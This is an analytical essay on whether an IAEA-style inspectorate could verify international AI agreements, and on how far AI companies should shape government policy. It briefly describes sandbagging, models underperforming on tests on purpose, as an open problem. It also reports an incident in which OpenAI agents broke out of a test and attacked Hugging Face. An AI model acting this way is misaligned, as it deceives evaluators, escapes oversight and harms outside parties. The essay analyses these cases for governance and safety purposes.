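Safeguards also reassure countries about neighbours that could build a bomb but have chosen not to. Japan keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, enough for roughly a thousand bombs or more by the IAEA's measure. China complains about the stockpile, but the agency's inspectors account for it and have reported no sign that Japan has diverted any. Because of these inspections, China and South Korea don't have to rely on Japan's assurances alone.

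## Does the comparison with the IAEA hold for AI?

The comparison holds fairly well for counting physical materials. Inspectors could count advanced chips in declared data centres much as they count nuclear material, because few companies can make such chips and the largest sites are hard to hide. The comparison holds less well for finished models, which anyone who has the file can copy, and for AI's dangers, which experts still dispute. AI also has no clear equivalent of the reactors that governments got in return for accepting inspection. Inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a chip has been computing, so the American claim that nobody could verify China's compliance is partly right for now.

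### Who makes the comparison

People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" want different things. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), the company's leaders at the time, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. The IAEA has no comparable power to restrict the use of reactors, so the three men were using its name for a stronger body. They also wanted the authority to leave some questions to individual countries, such as what an AI is allowed to say.

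UN Secretary-General Guterres was vaguer. In June 2023 he told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised for its expertise and limited regulatory role. A month later, at the Security Council, he also named the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. These bodies do very different work, so he seems to have had in mind some kind of respected expert organisation, with or without inspectors.

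Prime Minister Støre of Norway made the comparison with the IAEA in September 2026, when he and President Stubb of Finland launched their appeal, Anews reported. As the appeal is worded, their institution might do little more than call meetings. A news-agency summary in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) made it sound tougher, because in the Norwegian wording the institution would summon states that cross the limits. That would be closer to what the IAEA's Board does.

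A commentator in The Indian Express made the most precise use of the comparison. He wanted IAEA-type verification only for the most capable systems, carried out by monitoring computing power. He would leave scientific assessment to a separate body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

### Uranium, chips and copies

Like nuclear material, chips are physical and hard to produce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and does most of the specialised packaging. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. In this respect AI may be easier to control than nuclear energy, because many countries have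 uranium ore, but nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

Uranium particles can reveal an old enrichment plant, but a chip keeps no trace of its past work. A chip that trained a banned model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions, so inspectors would have to rely on the developer's records.

Finished models are even harder to monitor. An inventory can show that plutonium is missing, but it can't show that someone has copied a model's weights, because the developer still has the original. A thief also needs far fewer chips to run the copy than the developer needed to train the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they accept that a frontier model might be dangerous when used on a smaller scale.

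An AI inspectorate might catch a company training a dangerous model, but it would have little control over a model that had already leaked, because a copy can run on servers that thousands of businesses own. The nearest nuclear parallel to a stolen model is a stolen bomb design. The IAEA doesn't control bomb designs either, but they are useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Private companies and powerful states

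McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and help to define what counts as safe. McNamara adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were. This is a good reason for an inspectorate to be careful about whose advice it takes.

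Private ownership of AI facilities doesn't by itself rule out inspection. The IAEA's inspectors spend much of their time at civilian sites, including power stations owned by private utilities in countries such as Japan. The government accepts the duty and requires the owner to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to private plants in the same way, and its rules on managed access protect their trade secrets.

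A more important difference is which countries must accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes them compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would above all need to cover the United States and China, which already have the most capable models. An AI body that copied the IAEA's terms could inspect those two countries only with their consent, while inspections would be compulsory for countries such as Norway. The mutual inspections between the United States and Russia under New START are a better precedent for the United States and China.

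### A danger that experts dispute

After Hiroshima no government doubted what an atomic bomb could do, and other countries can usually detect a nuclear test with seismometers. Experts disagree about what AI could do. McNamara contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, the AI scientist who left Google in 2023 to warn that AI might take control from people, with specialists who see little hard evidence of a threat to human survival. Some of them think nuclear comparisons distract from more realistic dangers, such as failures in the software that runs national infrastructure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's "AI czar", also doubts that a catastrophe is near, and said in June 2026 that there was "very little evidence" of one, according to FOX Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

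The IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium comes from the physics of a bomb, whereas a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is only a stand-in for danger, because computing power doesn't determine what a model can do. Baker and colleagues separate the problem of checking that developers obey a limit from the problem of showing that the limit works. Inspectors might prove that a developer trained a model with less computation than the limit allowed, or that the model scored below some limit on a test, but governments would still need other evidence that the limit made anyone safer.

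Testing the model directly avoids the stand-in, but a model may do worse on a test than it could, either because its developer trained it to or because it has learned to. Researchers call this sandbagging. Inspectors do not face this problem when they weigh plutonium. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats sandbagging as an open problem.

### What countries would get in return

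States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly to get help with nuclear power. Krawec (2026) suggests in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that AI may have an equivalent of this bargain, but leaves the question for later research.

The obvious equivalent of a reactor would be chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models, but these may be less attractive. A reactor stays in the country after the supplier leaves, while a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did on American orders in June 2026. Chinese companies also give capable models away, so a government can get fairly good AI without accepting inspections. It would have a stronger reason to accept them if frontier models were much better than the free ones and it were confident of keeping access.

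None of this would persuade the United States or China, which already have frontier AI. The reward for each would have to be the other's restraint, so each would need a way to check that restraint.

### "We can't verify"

In September 2026 Sacks told Fox News that AI differs from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union: "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he thought it would be impossible to tell whether China was keeping any AI commitment, and that slowing down would "hand the whole ball game to China". He had been more open to a deal four months earlier, when, according to FOX Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he thought limited talks were worthwhile and that the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards.

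Whether anyone can verify an AI commitment depends on what it covers. In July 2025, Harack and 26 colleagues, led from Oxford, rated how verifiable several kinds of agreement were. They thought governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, and could share chips or knowledge if the sender tolerated some risk of misuse. They concluded that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

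Sacks was right about the present, at least for the agreement he had in mind, a slower pace of development, but he was wrong to treat the situation as permanent. The United States couldn't count the warheads inside Soviet missiles in 1972 either, but it could once the two sides had agreed to inspections and worked out how to conduct them. The comparable work on AI is recent. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter from August 2026, dates the field to a paper written a month before the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

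Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that real talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules bound its own companies, the Associated Press reported.

Baker and colleagues break the task into four claims that a suspicious government would want to check:

- Each declared training run happened as the developer described it.
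- The safety tests on the resulting model were genuine.
- The known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever claim was easiest to fake. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false training record but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the government would build a hidden site, and the 90% chance of catching false records would make little difference.

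### Finding the chips

The search for hidden sites starts with accounting for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of these, leaving about a million unexplained. That number is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

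Inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's survey of data centres located just 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A registry could record the location of every new chip from the factory onwards, but inspectors would still have to search for the older ones.

Some of the checks are already familiar from trade. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres and live video tours in which an auditor directs the person with the camera. It also proposes asking buyers at short notice to return chips, which would be hard for a buyer who had secretly resold them. The paper rates the video checks as relatively established and the return requests as novel, and suggests governments could test all of these checks on exports before relying on them in an AI agreement.

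Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. In the version most like nuclear accounting, companies would file confidential lists of their hardware. She gave it a low rating because no international body has the authority to demand those lists, which isn't evidence against a treaty that would create such a body. She gave her highest rating to a public database of company announcements, shipping records, research papers and leaks, which researchers could build without anyone's permission.

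Governments can also look for data centres in satellite images, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists among the methods that need little or no approval from the suspected country. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images of data centres recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that.

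Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily day and night. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

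### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count the chips, record their hardware models and install cameras, but they cannot see what the chips are computing.

Power meters inside the building could help with that, in a way that resembles the IAEA's stocktaking:

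Computation unaccounted for = total estimated from power use − computation in declared jobs

Engineers would need to know how much power a given job should use, and Baker and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem. Small percentage errors matter at large sites, as they do in a large plutonium plant. If a data centre performed 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a period and the estimate was 10% out, the error could hide a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

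Another method checks the training records by repeating small parts of the run:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights, with the code and data that led from one snapshot to the next.
2. For each snapshot it gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the contents without revealing them. The developer cannot later substitute another file without changing the string.
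3. After the run, inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
4. A trusted computer repeats the training in those intervals and compares each result with the next saved snapshot.

Harack and colleagues propose doing the last step in a neutral data centre that the two governments would build and guard together, so that neither could read the other's models, but nobody has built such a centre.

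*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says this kind of replay takes little computing power but gives only statistical guarantees. If a developer has faked 5% of the intervals and inspectors repeat 50 intervals, the chance that they miss every fake is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. This assumes that a fake interval always fails when repeated, which isn't certain. Baker and colleagues still want tests for data and code that a developer has designed to pass a partial replay. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, would give stronger guarantees but need far more computing power.

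A replay also shows only that the declared run took place, and the developer may have run another job without declaring it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to partly close this gap by recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world. Harack and colleagues prefer such devices to new features inside the chips. They think engineers might get them working in as little as several months of focused effort, whereas new chips take years to design and spread. A simple device is also easier to trust, because nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

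The least technical methods may be available first. Governments could protect whistleblowers, let inspectors interview staff and use their own spies. Baker and colleagues count each of these as a separate layer of verification, alongside three hardware-based layers. A large secret training project would require many people to keep quiet, but the Soviet biological weapons programme hid its scale for well over a decade despite having tens of thousands of staff.

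| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip and where it is | Feasible, but no international body runs one | Chips sold before it starts |
| Site inspection | How many chips a known site has | Ready | Does not show what they computed |
| Satellites and electricity records | Whether large undeclared sites exist | Satellites work above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites |
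| Power meters at the chips | Whether declared jobs explain all the computation | Research | Margin of error |
| Replay of training records | Whether a declared run was genuine | Research | Faked records and undeclared runs |
| Network devices | What data moved between chips or left the site | Research | Nobody has proved them at scale |
| Security features in chips | Which code and models the chips ran | Partly available, not yet secure enough | Trust in the manufacturer |
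| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possibly any violation | Usable with little preparation | Depends on people talking |

A limited agreement could use the methods that are ready. The United States and China could declare their largest data centres, allow visits to count the chips, and use satellites to watch for undeclared sites. These checks would show each government roughly how much training the other could do, but not whether a particular training run had skipped a required safety test.

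### The same model on fewer chips

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore manage 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, and would reach the threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ in

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

Such a cluster draws around 100 MW, and other governments would probably find it well before the run ended unless its owners had disguised it. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be closer to the limit of detection, but it would need almost four years to complete the same run.

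Better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. The table shows how many H100s could reach the same capability in the same 145 days, assuming the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years from now | Computation for the same capability | H100s needed for 145 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW |
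| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 33,000 | 33 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,700 | 4 MW |

By the third year the site would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. This would happen sooner with newer chips, since each does more work than an H100, or with training methods that spread one run over several small sites. Harack and colleagues assume these methods will work well. It would happen later if algorithms improved more slowly, or if a secret project lacked the best ones.

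A treaty body could lower the threshold to keep pace, but it would then have many more sites to check. The IAEA has never had this problem, because engineers have not been cutting the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb by two thirds every year. Its significant quantity of plutonium has been 8 kg for decades.

This is the strongest technical reason to doubt that an IAEA for AI would last, and it also makes an early start more valuable. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Every year without tracking adds to the chips that inspectors would have to find in that search.

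### When cheating pays

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a government would gain G from cheating if nobody noticed and lose L if others caught it, and suppose the probability of being caught is p. Its expected return from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating has a negative expected value when p, the chance of being caught, is greater than G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss if caught. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 5, inspectors need a better than 67% chance of catching the cheat, but if the loss is 40, they need a better than 20% chance.

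Combining weak methods can raise the chance of detection. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation would together have a 66% chance, which is just short of the rate required for the smaller loss and far above that for the larger one. But this holds only if the methods are independent and all three apply to the way the government chose to cheat. Methods for checking declared data centres, for example, would not find a hidden one.

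The formula also assumes that a government loses its gain when others catch it. That would be true if inspectors stopped a training run halfway. If they discovered the run afterwards, the government would already have the model and could make copies. Compliance would then be the better choice only if p were greater than G ÷ L. With a loss of 40, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 25%. With a loss of 5, even certain detection would not deter the government, because its gain from the model would exceed the penalty.

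Sacks's argument is strongest for someone who expects an enormous gain. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, G might be 1,000 instead of 10, and inspectors would need a 96% chance of detection even if the loss were 40. No method in use or under study can guarantee that against a determined state. But if Sacks believes there is little evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, it's less clear why he should expect one secret training run to give a country such dominance.

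His own estimate of the American lead, which he put at "six to nine months" in June, also weakens his case. If China cheated during a joint pause, it would first have to close that gap, and a 145-day run takes almost five months. If inspectors noticed within the first two months, the United States could resume its own work while still ahead. This protection would shrink with the lead, and it is uncertain because a single very large run might close the gap faster than Chinese companies have so far.

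Governments can also raise L without new technology. They could agree in advance that a country caught cheating would lose its supply of chips, or that the others would resume training at once. The threat would have to be believable. A government that expected a response as slow as the Security Council's to North Korea would put L close to zero, and better inspectors would hardly change its decision.

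## Should AI companies shape what governments decide?

AI companies should shape what governments decide, but how much depends on what the companies are doing. Governments need evidence from companies and lose little by listening to their proposals. But governments should not let companies write the rules on how much danger is acceptable, because company profits depend on those rules and voters cannot remove company directors. Companies also sometimes refuse government demands. They have a good claim to decide what they sell, but a much weaker claim to disobey a law. AI companies did all of these things in 2026.

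### What companies asked of the Security Council

The heads of three American AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, and some of what they offered was evidence diplomats would have struggled to get from anyone else. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

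The three men also proposed rules, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which record everything an agent did.

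None of the requests on that list would create an authority that could stop a company from releasing a model, although Altman and two colleagues had proposed one in 2023. Altman had come closer to that idea in a July Financial Times article, which proposed a US-led forum that could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and would supply AI to the countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a forum would probably also bring OpenAI customers.

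The proposals tended to suit their proposers' businesses. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, called for more open-source AI. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to consider what proposers would give up under their own proposals. Anthropic would give up almost nothing under a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up much more by sharing full agent traces, which could expose both their mistakes and their methods.

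Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Kratsios, speaking for the United States at the same meeting, opposed any global regulatory scheme. So the companies were asking for more international governance than their own government would accept.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He is right that nobody forces a company to build the next model. But if one company stops alone, the effect is mainly that its customers move to competitors, which is why Amodei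 wants all the companies to slow down together.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published eleven days before the Council met, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of agents can behave. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

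1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

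Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match it. In November, Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and he outlined five principles for legislation. They include mandatory risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but that precedent is less reassuring than he suggests. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what its supervisors had missed. His 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen this deference set in within three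 weeks of starting the job. Those examiners had legal authority, whereas an evaluator invited by Anthropic has only the access Anthropic grants, unless a legislature makes that access compulsory.

The second step has a legal problem, which Amodei acknowledges. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break American antitrust law, and a safety motive may not excuse them. An engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition was unsafe. If AI companies want binding limits on their pace, they will probably need a government to impose or at least approve those limits.

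The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time and that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. Companies that did this would be writing rules as well as proposing them.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump in September. It is a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company is to have four layers of control:

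- It monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing independently.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

All the reports therefore go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to the government, so an outside auditor could find that a company's controls had failed and the public might never hear about it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

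Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him describing what the companies were doing as "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves".

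The accord is still better than nothing. Before it, no document committed all six companies to an outside audit, and a company that breaks its commitment could face the deceptive-practice claims that Arnold & Porter describe. But voluntary promises on AI have lapsed quietly before. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team responsible for that research less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received that share.

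If Congress later turned the accord into law using standards the companies had agreed at their own meetings, it would be adopting the industry's draft. Legislators could change the draft, but they would start from a text every large company had already accepted and would have to explain why they wanted something stricter.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the US Defense Department every lawful use of its Claude models, a condition the department wanted its AI suppliers to accept. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the armed forces were using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree to the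 department's condition. He warned that he might otherwise compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry, or label it a risk to the military's supply chain.

Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Relations can't have broken down completely, because Amodei signed the White House accord seven months after the deadline.

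The Pentagon argued that authority over the military belongs to the elected President, who commands the armed forces, and to Congress, which decides what those forces may lawfully do. A company that builds fighter jets does not approve their missions. If a software supplier could enforce its own limits, a commander might discover during an operation that a system would not do what he needed. Officials added that they did not want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal.

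Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought today's models were too unreliable to choose targets on their own. He also thought surveillance law was out of date, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a profile of almost anyone.

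Anthropic was entitled to decline a contract. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and did so within hours, so Anthropic was not overruling the elected government. Punishing a supplier for its terms is much harder to defend than replacing it. But the Pentagon was right that a company's terms of use are a poor way to set the rules of war. A limit in one company's contract stops applying when the customer changes supplier, and the company can drop it at any time. If autonomous weapons need limits, Congress or a treaty should set them. Trump and Xi's spoken understanding in November on keeping humans involved in military decisions addressed the same subject, though in much looser terms than Anthropic's.

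The argument from freedom of contract also weakens as a company becomes harder to replace. A government can do without one supplier out of five, but the only supplier of a vital system would hold something like a veto. The argument also doesn't cover orders that have the force of law. When the US government told Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of two models, the company complied.

### What companies know

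The best reason to involve companies in decisions is that they have information governments lack. They hold unreleased models, training records and incident logs. Hugging Face could describe the July attack from the victim's side, but only OpenAI had the records of how its agents planned it.

Companies can also point out rules that won't work. During the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, American chemical manufacturers advised on inspection procedures and opened plants for trial visits. Some of what they wanted went into the rules on managed access. Their trade association later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. Without the industry's support, Senate approval would have been harder to win, and inspectors might have had to use untested procedures.

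Agreements that rely on companies' consent also move faster, though an industry usually agrees fastest to what it was going to do anyway. Six companies accepted the accord in a day, and several accepted the Paris Call's testing pledges in November, while the Council of Europe's convention still has only one ratification.

Governments can use information from AI companies without giving those companies a say in the decision. A witness to a road accident has information that the court needs, but this does not entitle the witness to help decide the verdict. If a government needs test results or incident logs, it can require companies by law to hand them over, instead of offering influence in exchange.

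### Interests and capture

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a potential $30 trillion market. A leader gains if everyone slows down equally, because its rivals cannot catch up. In his essay, Amodei comes close to conceding this when he promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

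Chinese commentators make a similar charge against the United States as a whole. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A treaty first drafted at an American company would face this suspicion from the start of negotiations, whatever its terms.

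On the other side, thezvi, a critic who takes the dangers more seriously than Amodei does, calls the standard Anthropic sets for the rest of the industry "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anyone who agrees will worry less about rules that favour Anthropic than about governments treating Anthropic's proposals as the strictest option available.

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is what normally happens, because a company gains a great deal from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. In debates about AI, people often use the term more narrowly, to mean that big developers want costly rules to shut out small ones.

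The size of that danger depends on the threshold. Suppose audits and evaluators cost each company $20 million a year. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 H100s for 145 days, uses about 348 million chip-hours and costs roughly $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. The audits would add about 3%, which would not deter anyone who could afford the run. If better algorithms led regulators to lower the threshold to 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, a run at the new limit would cost less than $80 million, and the same audits would add about a quarter. A high threshold therefore does little to protect the leaders from competition, but each time it is lowered they gain more protection, unless audits also become cheaper.

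Experts seem more worried about the opposite problem, that industry influence will leave AI with no regulation, weak rules, or rules that favour some goals over others. This was the main fear among seventeen AI policy specialists whom Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews don't measure how often this influence occurs, but there are documented cases. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, and that several of its suggestions had reached the text the European Parliament approved. The lobbying didn't succeed completely,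 since the final act put duties on general-purpose models that OpenAI has to meet.

AI companies also work against each other. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. Legislators can learn a lot when rival companies check each other's claims. But the companies share some interests, and none is likely to campaign for laws that would make it liable.

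### No mandate from voters

AI companies already make decisions that would normally belong to a public authority. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was letting only selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks, use its Mythos model, and had just added another 150 organisations. Limiting access to a dangerous model may well be prudent, but the organisations Anthropic left out and their governments had nobody to appeal to.

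AI companies mostly admit that relying on them is a problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023 that the world could not trust a handful of big technology companies to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the Council in 2026 that anyone who claims to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council*, 2026). At the same meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

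Polls suggest that the public distrusts companies but does not trust governments much more. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. When Pew asked people in 25 countries later that year whom they trusted to regulate AI, the median was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026, and opinions may have shifted since. The results give companies no mandate, but they also suggest that people would trust a rule little more just because a government made it. Distrust of both is a reason to have AI tested by people who are independent of companies and governments.

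### Three ways to handle an industry

Existing treaties and organisations treat industry very differently. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which states founded in 1919 to set standards for work, gives it the largest role. Each member country sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. The delegates vote individually, and a new convention needs two thirds of the votes cast.

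If every delegate to the ILO's conference votes, governments have half the votes and cannot pass a convention alone. Employers have a quarter, which is too few to block one alone, but they can if slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates join them. Employers also have influence outside the votes. In 2012 they objected to the view of the ILO's legal experts that one of its conventions protects the right to strike. That year, the conference's committee on compliance could not agree on which countries to examine. In 2023 the ILO's governing body sent the right-to-strike question to the International Court of Justice.

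An AI body could copy this system, but it is unclear who would take the workers' seats. Workers have trade unions, with members, elections and dues, but the people whom an escaped agent or an engineered disease might harm have no such organisation. Governments could easily fill the company seats and leave the others to whoever turned up. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in 2026, had a similar problem. It has seats for companies, and an open letter protested against the exclusion of civil society.

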